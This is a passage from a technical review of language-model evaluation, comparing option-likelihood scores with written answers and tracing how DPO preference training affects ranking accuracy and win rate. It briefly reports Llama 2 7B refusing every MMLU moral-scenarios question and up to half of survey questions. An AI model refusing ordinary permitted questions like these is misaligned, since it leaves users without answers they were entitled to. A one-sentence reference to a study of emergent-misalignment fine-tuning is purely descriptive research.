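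The prompt matters because every probability in the table is conditional on it. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured how likely language models are to reply with a bare, valid number when they have to choose one. With a range of 30, this probability was between 0.211 and nearly 1 in the instruction-tuned setups the study kept for analysis, but as low as 0.002 in others. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it was below 0.0001 when the evaluator supplied the start of the reply. Scoring only bare numbers would therefore cover nearly all of one setup's outputs and almost none of another's.

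Comparisons between models often change the prompt as well. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives base models a statement to complete and instruction-tuned models a direct question, in the chat template if there is one. Each format suits its kind of model, but any difference between their results reflects both the training and the prompt.

Reasoning breaks the link in another way. If the model writes some working $z$ before its answer $a$, the probability of the answer is an average over all the workings it might write:

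$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z)$$

A question might ask for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. Right after "Answer:", a model might give "90 km/h" a probability of 0.40 and the correct "72 km/h" only 0.30. When it writes out the working, it might divide by 2.5 in 90% of its outputs and then answer 72 in 98% of those, so at least 88% of its written answers would be correct. The option score accurately measures the model's immediate guess, which users never see. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) similarly notes that confidence scores taken from the first token of a reply do not measure the probability of the answer a model eventually gives after reasoning.

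### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when one meaning has several wordings. The wordings share a fixed amount of probability, so an option can score low because the model assigns more of it to a synonym. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada". If the evaluator writes the correct option as "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 ranks "Canada" higher, although its knowledge of geography is the same.

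Flipping the questions in COPA removes the competition between different wordings of the same answer. COPA is a test in which the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. The original version compares how probable "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" are after "The bar closed because". The flipped version compares how probable "the bar closed" is after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both options are now scored on the same words, so neither is scored lower for unusual wording. In the original version, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 nats and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first was about 55 times as probable even though the two mean nearly the same. In the flipped version, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 nats after either time.

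Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface form competition is the main reason total and average log-probabilities do worse than their corrected score. The accuracies support this less clearly than the examples do. Flipping the questions raised accuracy under the total score from 69.0% to 73.0% for a GPT-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters, but lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest GPT-3 model. The flipped questions are less natural, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The experiment shows that wording can determine which option scores highest, but not how many benchmark errors wording causes in a large model.

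Their corrected score, domain-conditional PMI, takes an option's total log-probability and subtracts its log-probability after a short generic prompt, such as "because", instead of its unconditional log-probability. For the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0% and lowered it on ARC-Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Higher accuracy would not make the score a better guide to what the model writes, because the correction reweights the listed options without changing the model's output distribution. The correction can also penalize an answer for being the right response to many questions.

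### The coverage bound

How often the unlisted wordings favour one option is usually unknown, since nobody can list every way to express an answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, get around this by assuming the worst. Let $m=\sum_i p_i$ be the option coverage, the share of outputs that begin with one of the listed options as worded. Option $i$'s meaning has at least the probability of its listed wording. Option $j$'s meaning has at most the probability of its own listed wording plus everything outside the list:

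$$P(G_i)\ge p_i,\qquad P(G_j)\le p_j+(1-m)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$P(G_i)-P(G_j)\ge (p_i-p_j)-(1-m)$$

so option $i$ is certain to be the more frequent meaning if

$$p_i-p_j>1-m$$

Suppose the listed options have a total probability of $m=0.9$, with 0.6 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The gap between them is 0.3, which is larger than the 0.1 left for unlisted outputs. Even if every unlisted output expressed the second option, that option's total would reach only 0.4. The same condition ensures that no unlisted answer is the most frequent one, because none can have a probability above 0.1.

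With $m=0.02$ and option probabilities of 0.012 and 0.008, the gap is 0.004 and the unlisted share is 0.98. These scores don't establish which option the model expresses more often in its written answers. If each unlisted output expressed one of the two options, the second would be more frequent overall if it received more than 50.2% of those outputs.

The bound can never give a guarantee when coverage is one half or less, since the gap between two options cannot exceed their combined probability. It is also sensitive to the shared losses that preference optimization might cause. If every option loses $L$ nats, both the gap and the coverage shrink by the factor $e^{-L}$, and the guarantee survives only while

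$$L<\log\,(m+p_i-p_j)$$

In the example with 0.6 and 0.3, the right-hand side is $\log 1.2$, or 0.18 nats. If each option's probability falls by one sixth, the guarantee no longer holds, but unnormalized accuracy stays the same. Because $m+p_i-p_j$ is at most 2, a shared loss of more than 0.69 nats removes the guarantee on every question, however confident the model was.

The derivation assumes that no option is the beginning of another, since the same output would then count twice. Wiegreffe and colleagues found at most 24 such questions among 1,140 from MMLU, 5 among 500 from CommonsenseQA and none among 500 from OpenBookQA. The derivation also assumes that an output beginning with an option gives that option as its answer. This can fail, because a chat model can write "Magma is a common guess, but the core is mostly iron." If a share $s$ of all outputs begins with one option but ends up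 giving another, the gap has to exceed $1-m+2s$, because in the worst case the leader loses $s$ and the rival gains it.

Meeting the bound is sufficient for agreement but not necessary, because the bound counts all the unlisted outputs towards the runner-up, and in practice they may well favour the leader. If every meaning has the same ratio of unlisted to listed probability, the option scores and the written answers give the same order at any coverage. In the earlier question about Earth's atmosphere, "nitrogen" was 1.2 million times as probable as its rival, so it is very probably the more common written answer. The bound doesn't guarantee this, however, because the probability of "nitrogen" was only 0.018. When the bound isn't met, agreement depends on the unlisted outputs, and an evaluator has to sample some of them to check it.

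### How much of the output the options cover

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured coverage for six models on 1,140 MMLU questions. Their full-text prompt contained only the question, while their letter prompt also listed the options. The table gives the average coverage and, after the slash, the share of questions on which the bound guarantees the result, both in percent:

| Model | Full text, no solved example | Letters, no solved example | Letters, one solved example |
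|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.7 / 0.2 | 81.0 / 3.7 | 97.9 / 78.3 |
| GPT-3 curie | 0.8 / 0.4 | 69.6 / 0.0 | 98.5 / 78.8 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 1.2 / 0.5 | 67.5 / 1.1 | 98.7 / 88.2 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 1.1 / 0.9 | 67.6 / 20.8 | 97.6 / 93.7 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 2.7 / 0.8 | 99.2 / 98.9 | 99.4 / 98.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.2 / 0.9 | 99.8 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 100.0 |

With full-text options, coverage was below 3% for every model, and the bound held on fewer than one question in a hundred. Eight solved examples raised the share of questions where the bound held to 10.6% for text-davinci-003 and to less than 5% for the others. Full-text scores on these questions therefore depended on a small fraction of what the models would have written. The middle column shows that high coverage alone does not make the bound hold. GPT-3 curie began about 70% of its outputs with one of the four letters, but it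 spread them so evenly across the letters that the bound held on no question.

These models are old; the newest was current in early 2023. The contrast between formats is more likely to hold for newer models than the exact figures are, because there are many more ways to word a short answer than to give a letter.

Higher coverage did not always bring higher accuracy. With one solved example, switching from full text to letters raised OPT 30B's coverage on CommonsenseQA from 1.6% to 97.3% and cut its accuracy from 57.4% to 18.4%, slightly below chance. For text-davinci-003 on MMLU, the same switch raised coverage from 4.9% to 99.9% and accuracy from 47.5% to 65.3%. Across prompts, the rank correlation between coverage and accuracy on MMLU was −0.84 for OPT 30B and 0.98 for text-davinci-003.

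Coverage depends on the options' combined probability, while accuracy depends on which option is most probable. Listing the options without the question raised average coverage on MMLU from 0 to 67%. Adding the question raised coverage by only about 3 more points but accuracy by about 12. The list shows the model which strings are acceptable, and the question helps it choose among them. OPT 30B evidently learned the format from the prompt but could not match its answer to a letter.

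So coverage is evidence about whether the score represents the model's outputs, but it gives little evidence about whether those outputs are right. A model that begins every answer with a letter chosen at random has full coverage and chance accuracy. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) separates two related measures for base models: the correct option's probability among the listed options and its probability among all outputs. In the first example about Earth's core, "iron" has a probability of 0.71 among the listed options and 0.20 among all outputs. If all the options lost probability in the same proportion, only the second number would fall.

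### First-token scores against written answers

When options are labeled with letters, an evaluator can test agreement by comparing the most probable letter with the answer in the model's text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for six chat models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues from OpinionQA. The researchers asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. One method took the most probable option letter as the first token of the reply. The other let the model write its most probable reply token by token, and a trained classifier identified the chosen option or a refusal.

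On MMLU, the prompt told the model to give only a single letter and contained no solved examples. A follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added a Gemma model:

| Model | Questions on which the two answers differ | Accuracy from the first token | Accuracy from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
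| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The two methods disagreed about Mistral 7B v0.2's answer to one question in ten, but their accuracies were within half a point of each other because the disagreements nearly cancelled out. Similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence that option scores match the answers a model writes.

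These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models follow instructions better and may well begin with a letter when told to. The mismatch could still recur in any model that begins its reply differently from what the evaluator expects. Llama 2 often began with "Sure", and Gemma usually wrote "Answer:" before the letter. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues also scored the letters at the third token for Gemma and at the second for Llama 2, whose replies began with a space token. This made the scores slightly more stable, but the text answers remained more stable than the scores.

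The prompt probably explains most of the difference between these mismatches and the near-perfect coverage that Wiegreffe and colleagues measured with letters. After a solved example that ends in a bare letter, a model is likely to write another bare letter, while a chat model given a request tends to reply conversationally. The coverage bound holds only for outputs written after the same prompt, so a model can satisfy it on nearly every question of a five-example MMLU test and still answer differently in a chat window.

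An example in the prompt can also change which letter scores highest. When one of the prompts for the survey questions included a placeholder question with the line "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. Its text answers were spread more evenly. So an example that makes the model more likely to give a letter may also raise the score of the letter shown in the example.

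#### Refusals

On the survey questions, Llama 2 7B's first-token choice disagreed with its text output up to 66.2% of the time. The model refused to answer up to about half of the questions, but Wang and colleagues found that refusals explained only some of the mismatch. The same model also refused every question in an MMLU subject about moral scenarios. These refusals earn no points when the text is graded, but first-token scoring still selects the most probable letter and may count it as correct.

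Both scores can be useful when a model refuses to answer. The letter score may show that the model could distinguish the better option, and the text score shows that a user would get no answer. But only the text score can measure a change in refusals, so a benchmark that compares four letters could miss a drop in refusals like the one Razin and colleagues found after DPO.

#### Stability under small changes

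The follow-up by Wang and colleagues suggests that written answers are more stable than option scores for models whose two kinds of answer often differ, although some evaluators prefer option scores because they seem less noisy. Wang and colleagues introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is zero if the answer never changes. When they reordered the options, the entropy was 1.04 for Llama 2 7B's first-token answers and 0.68 for its text answers. For Gemma, it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B, which usually began with a letter as instructed, both were 0.52.

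They also applied PriDe, a method that estimates the model's general preference for certain letters and removes it from the scores. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the uncorrected text answers were still more accurate and less biased towards particular letters than the corrected first-token answers. One explanation is that the letters' relative probabilities carry little information at a position where the model is about to write "Sure" or "Answer:". Stable answers aren't necessarily right, since a model that refuses every question is also perfectly stable.

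### Full-text scores against graded answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared full-text option scoring with freely written answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program can check a written solution's final answer against the reference and a multiple-choice version also exists. For each problem, they recorded whether a grading method gave the same verdict, right or wrong, as the program.

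They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which discounts agreement by chance. If two methods agree on a share $P_o$ of the problems and mark shares $p$ and $q$ of the answers as correct, then

$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| How the answer is graded | Agreement with the checked written answer ($\pi$) |
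|---|---|
| The full-text option with the highest likelihood counts as the answer | 0.07 |
| The model sees all the options and picks one | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the written answer without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the written answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 compares the written answer with the reference | 0.98 |

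If two methods each marked half the answers correct, a $\pi$ of 0.07 would mean that they agreed on 53.5% of the problems, compared with 50% by chance. The full-text score contained almost no information about which problems the model could solve in writing. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the lack of reasoning may explain this. The model normally works through a problem before it answers, but option scoring measures the probability of the answer without any working before it.

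Some of the disagreement is due to chance. A model that cannot solve a problem still has a one-in-four chance of ranking the right option first out of four, so option scoring can mark the problem correct even if the model would never write that answer. The value of 0.07 reflects both the difference between choosing an answer and writing one and the difference between guessing immediately and reasoning first. It also comes from one model on hard mathematics, where working through the problem matters a great deal. Agreement could be much higher on simple recall questions, such as the one about Earth's core.

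Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from written answers, but the verdicts on individual problems again matched poorly ($\pi = 0.43$).

Chandak and colleagues compared written answers with a reference, a method they call answer matching, and found that it also worked outside mathematics. Two annotators graded four models' responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two harder science and knowledge tests. Recent models used as matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. The method requires questions that have a single answer and make sense without their options. Only 493 of about 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of 198 GPQA-Diamond questions qualified. Many multiple-choice questions rely on the options to show how specific an answer should be.

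The grading method changed the ranking of models as well as their scores. Several proprietary chat models moved up when they had to write answers without seeing options, and some open models moved down. On the GPQA-Diamond questions suitable for this format, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models. In the multiple-choice format, models could write before choosing, so the comparison shows the effect of having options separately from any effect of likelihood scoring.

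Options can also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 87% on HellaSwag and 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. A model could therefore rank options correctly by using patterns that would not help it write an answer, though this result doesn't show that other models do so.

### Probability and correctness across questions and within one

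Likelihood scoring would still be attractive if more probable texts were generally more likely to be right. Zenn and Geiping tested whether they are in *When are likely answers right?* (June 2026), using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks. They generated responses with eight decoding methods, recorded each response's log-probability, and checked whether it was correct.

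Across a benchmark's questions, responses with higher log-probability were often more likely to be correct. This held for nearly all the post-trained models and benchmarks. Base models varied more and showed the opposite pattern on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions. The correlation was strongest on mathematics and tended to be higher where the model was more accurate. Easy questions probably get confident, correct responses, so log-probability partly measures how hard a question is for the model.

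Among responses to the same question, the relationship between log-probability and correctness mostly disappeared. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses per question at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, and computed the rank correlation between the two for each question. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, where the average was positive. When they chose the final answer by majority vote, giving more weight to probable responses often did worse than counting every response equally.

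A multiple-choice benchmark compares texts for a single question, so the weaker result is the relevant one. Option scores are still informative, since models rank the correct option first far more often than chance on many benchmarks. All 32 responses came from the model itself and were probably fairly likely under it, whereas an exam's wrong options can include texts the model would almost never write. The responses' log-probabilities also depend on length and phrasing, which can easily outweigh a small difference due to correctness. The finding is most worrying for questions whose top options have close scores, because training changes accuracy through those questions.

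The equal-weight vote estimates which answer the model gives most often. An answer's frequency is the total probability of all the responses that reach it, whereas a single response's log-probability leaves out the others. An answer that the model can reach through a hundred different responses can be its most frequent one, even if each response is less probable than the only response that reaches a wrong answer.

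*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives an example from one IFEval prompt in which a validator that judged correctness gave low scores to some high-likelihood responses and high scores to some low-likelihood ones. Subtracting a PMI-style baseline for how common each text is brought the likelihoods and validator scores into closer agreement. This fits the idea that part of a text's probability reflects its wording, although one prompt can't show how common the problem is.

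### Which kind of training causes the mismatch

None of these comparisons isolates preference optimization from instruction tuning in general. The two studies of first-token scores tested finished chat models, without checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Chandak and colleagues compared ways of grading finished models. Zenn and Geiping compared base models with post-trained ones, and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, so any difference could come from supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization or a later stage. Wiegreffe and colleagues list as a limitation that they had no directly comparable pair of models with and without instruction tuning.

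The missing experiment would give the same prompts to a supervised model and the model DPO produces from it, then record option scores, coverage and sampled answers for each question. If coverage fell but the sampled answers kept their meaning, DPO would have changed only the wording. If their meaning changed while the top-scoring option stayed the same, the benchmark would have missed a change in behaviour.

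*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a similar design for another kind of fine-tuning, which makes models give harmful or misaligned responses. It measures how much fine-tuning raises the average log-probability per token of a fixed misaligned response relative to a fixed aligned one. This measure does not directly estimate how often the model writes misaligned text, so the study also samples responses and has a judge model grade them. Researchers who train on preference pairs face the same choice between ranking accuracy, which compares the probabilities of given responses, and win rate, which depends on what the model writes.

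## Ranking responses and writing good ones: experiments during preference training

Several research groups have measured how well the same models rank responses by likelihood and how well they write responses during preference training. Both abilities can improve early in training, and then one can get worse while the other keeps improving.

### A preference pair as a two-option question

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It works like a full-text benchmark in which the prompt is the question, the two responses are the options, and the annotators' choice is the correct answer. Calculated from total log-probabilities, it corresponds to unnormalized accuracy. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) also calculate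 a version from the average log-probability per token, which is close to normalized accuracy. They warn that this version may mean little in practice, since it is unclear how to sample text from length-normalized probabilities.

Reward accuracy instead counts a pair as correct if training has moved the log-probability gap towards the preferred response. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −200 nats and the rejected one −150, and training changes these values to −210 and −180. The gap has moved from −50 to −30, so reward accuracy counts the pair as correct, but ranking accuracy counts it as wrong because the rejected response's log-probability is still 30 nats higher. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats the warning that success on reward accuracy does not imply success on ranking accuracy. Ranking accuracy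 is closer to how exam benchmarks are scored, since they never subtract a reference model's scores.

### DPO leaves most rankings as they were

Chen and colleagues tested more than a dozen open models on six preference datasets. Most of the preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, the chat model Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 54% with length normalization and 42% without it. Length helps explain the score below chance, since preferred responses are usually longer. Most models scored above 90% on one synthetic dataset with length normalization.

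The study includes two models both before and after DPO:

| Model and dataset | Per-token ranking accuracy, before → after | Total ranking accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, HH test set | 49.5% → 50.9% | 46.2% → 46.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, AlpacaFarm | 54.5% → 54.3% | 41.5% → 42.1% |
| Zephyr 7B, synthetic pairs | 94.3% → 95.1% | 78.9% → 79.6% |
| Tulu 2 7B, HH test set | 51.8% → 51.4% | 46.7% → 46.1% |
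| Tulu 2 7B, AlpacaFarm | 53.2% → 53.4% | 41.9% → 42.1% |
| Tulu 2 7B, synthetic pairs | 94.3% → 94.4% | 77.8% → 77.7% |

No score changed by more than 1.4 points, and four of the twelve fell. Scores for written responses can change far more. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), DPO raised a supervised Zephyr model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.3% to 12.9%. That was a separate training run with different prompts, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

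Chen and colleagues ran DPO three times each on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using the HH dialogues, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mainly because DPO widened the gap between the two responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

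### How far the loss must fall to correct a ranking

The same paper has a theorem that explains why a falling loss corrects so few rankings. Let $c$ be the reference model's error on a pair, meaning the number of nats by which it favours the rejected response:

$$c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

If $\delta$ is the trained model's gap, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, the DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\delta+c))$. The ranking is correct when $\delta\ge0$, and the loss falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Setting $\delta=0$ therefore gives the exact threshold:

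$$\text{the ranking is correct}\iff\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the thresholds are:

| Reference error $c$ | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Implied certainty that annotators prefer $y_w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 73% |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. If the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 50 nats higher than the chosen one, the loss can fall to 0.01 while the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly.

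Errors of this size are common with long responses, because differences accumulate over hundreds of tokens. In one extreme case that Chen and colleagues print from HH, a user says they will look up reviews of a VPN service. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice on comparing VPNs, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Pythia's reference error on this pair is 457.6 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to correct the ranking. The average loss on this pair after training was 3.05, well above the starting value, so on average training had moved the model further from the correct ranking.

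Even a perfectly trained model would leave some errors in place. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers $y_w$, the ideal DPO solution moves the gap by

$$\frac1\beta\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a three-to-one majority adds 11 nats in favor of the preferred response, so the ideal model corrects an error of 10 nats but not one of 50. Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate the best ranking accuracy that DPO or RLHF could reach on AlpacaFarm. For Zephyr-7B-DPO without length normalization, this ceiling ranged from 90% to 100% over several values of $\beta$, while the observed accuracy was 42%. These ceilings are generous because four agreeing votes are weak evidence of near certainty, yet the calculation treated unanimous preferences as practically certain, which adds about 69 nats at $\beta=0.1$.

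Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use the same algebra to define an "undesirable solution space", the set of models that have reduced the rejected response's lead without removing it. They point out that the gradient weight shrinks as the lead does, which works against the correction. If the rejected response starts 50 nats ahead and $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0067 by the time the two responses are equally probable, so the pair has little influence when its ranking is about to change.

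Yang and colleagues' claim that such a model violates human preferences is too strong for whole responses, because probability is divided among different wordings, as it is with exam options. A model can give "You're welcome." a higher probability than one particular paragraph of advice even if it nearly always gives some kind of advice.

### Win rate rises with ranking accuracy, then falls

Chen and colleagues tested how ranking accuracy relates to win rate by saving checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during one pass of DPO. At each checkpoint, they calculated ranking accuracy and had the model answer 500 prompts from the training data. GPT-4 then compared these answers with the reference model's to determine the win rate. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy continued to rise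 but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was also still falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the drop in win rate.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference model. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction among models trained with $\gamma$ of 1.25 or more, where the reference model had the strongest influence. The researchers speculate that widening the gap too far damages the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining.

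The evidence for the reversal comes from one small model, one dataset and one automatic judge, but later studies support parts of it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four passes over a set of Reddit posts and summaries. After two or more passes, a DPO variant designed to resist likelihood displacement beat ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin. The paper attributes this to over-optimization, where further training makes the model's output worse. The paper tracks the log-probabilities of preferred responses rather than ranking accuracy, so it supports only the claim that long DPO training can harm the writing.

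*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) found more agreement between ranking and writing. It trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on ranked lists of responses. All the methods designed for ranked lists brought the models' ordering closer to the target order, and most of the reported win rates against the untrained models were above 50%. But better ranking didn't always come with better writing. A version of DPO for ranked lists won 68.91% of comparisons when used to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only 48.57% when used to train one with 8 billion. These results are for finished models, so they don't rule out a reversal later in training.

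### Online training: weaker classifiers, better writers

Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning the pairs are fixed before training starts. In online training, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a separate preference model picks the better one, and the language model learns from that pair. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using the same loss for both. That loss is IPO, a relative of DPO that aims to widen the gap by a fixed amount instead of widening it indefinitely.

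The language models had 770 million parameters in most experiments. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human annotators. It both labeled the original pairs and judged the responses the language models wrote, so a disagreement between annotators and judge can't explain the results. The four tasks were summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

Tang and colleagues also used each trained language model as a classifier of the original pairs. The classifier predicts that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$ if the following number is positive:

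$$f_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

The second term subtracts the log-ratio of the supervised model that training started from. This makes the accuracy a reward accuracy, so its percentages are not comparable with the ranking accuracies Chen and colleagues report.

Offline training raised this accuracy to between 60% and 70%, while with online training it stayed below about 50%. Yet the online models wrote better responses. They reached higher peak win rates on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the supervised model. Tang and colleagues estimated each accuracy from 256 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. A result slightly below 50% is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, but the difference between the online and offline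 models is much larger than the standard error.

Online training doesn't train a model to classify that fixed set of pairs, because the responses it learns from change with the model. The comparison between online and offline models therefore doesn't show that learning to classify harms writing. The comparison among offline models is more informative, since they were all trained on the same kind of objective. Tang and colleagues found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate there too. Even the online models could not classify pairs of their own responses significantly better than chance.

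One possible explanation is that online training uses a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. Performance improved little on most tasks, but came much closer to the online result on general chat. Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model. Training on pairs of excellent responses from a finished online model hardly helped. These results suggest that a pair is most useful when it contains text the model is currently likely to write, which also fits the squeezing effect.

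Tang and colleagues did not use state-of-the-art models, but a recent study found a similar, though less consistent, advantage with a newer one. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in three rounds, each using new responses from the current model. After the third round, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 45.32%, compared with 37.02% for offline DPO. Against an older GPT-4 model, however, offline DPO reached 66.40%, higher than the 61.44% and 64.87% reached after the first two rounds.

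The same study shows how much a win rate depends on the details of the comparison. Against GPT-4o, offline DPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than a supervised model, but against the older GPT-4 it had a lower raw win rate. GPT-4o judged all the comparisons, and it had also labeled the training pairs and written some of the responses in them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning preferences specific to GPT-4o.

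### Higher likelihood without better responses

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once it is large enough. They tried six settings for each method and measured the average log-probability per token of held-out preferred and rejected responses at every checkpoint.

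They then had the models answer 433 varied prompts and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. If the reward model scores the trained model's answer $r_v$ and the competitor's $r_c$, the win probability is $\sigma(r_v-r_c)$.

A higher log-probability for preferred responses did not reliably increase win probability. A single-peaked curve fitted the relationship better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by about a quarter for both model sizes. The best checkpoints were often in the middle of the range, rather than those that combined the highest probability for preferred responses with the lowest for rejected ones. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two probabilities were associated with falling win probability after about 1,000 training steps. Response length does not seem to explain this, since Shi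 and colleagues found no significant correlation between output length and the log-probability of preferred responses.

A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses can accompany both worse factual answers and a better win rate on open-ended ones, even when both tests use generated text. Models that gave preferred responses a higher log-probability did better on two sets of factual questions with written answers. A moderate fall in that log-probability went with more varied outputs and often with better open-ended answers.

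Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that a model has gone too far. Both come from the ten most likely next tokens:

- The entropy of these ten probabilities starts to fall after rising earlier in training. At first, preferred responses lose probability to plausible alternatives, so the distribution becomes more even. When the entropy turns downward, the model is starting to concentrate on other tokens, which may be irrelevant or nonsensical. With DPO and IPO, this turn often coincided with the peak in win probability.
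- The total probability of the ten tokens shrinks. More of the model's choices then come from the long tail of unlikely tokens, which can make it switch languages in the middle of a response. This happened with the hinge loss, although the entropy was still rising.

A developer can monitor both signs without a judge, and Shi and colleagues suggest using them to decide when to stop training. They tested the signs on only two models from one company, with a proprietary reward model and private prompts, so the right thresholds for other models are unknown. Developers would still need to measure option coverage separately, because the ten most likely tokens may hold nearly all the probability at the start of an answer even if none of them begins a listed option.

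### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives two theoretical reasons why the DPO loss and the win rate can disagree. The first is that the loss averages over a fixed set of pairs, while the win rate weights each response by how often the model writes it. The loss can therefore improve while the win rate falls, as in the earlier "Mostly magma" example. Ranking accuracy can also improve while the win rate falls, for the same reason.

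The second reason applies even if every pair is fresh. The DPO loss measures how well the model's log-ratios predict the annotators' choices, and a model can predict those choices badly while writing the best response most of the time. Zhang and Ranganath illustrate this with three responses. Annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and A to C about 93% of the time. The losses and win rates below follow from these numbers with $\beta=1$, when each pair has one response from the trained model and one from the reference model:

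| | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
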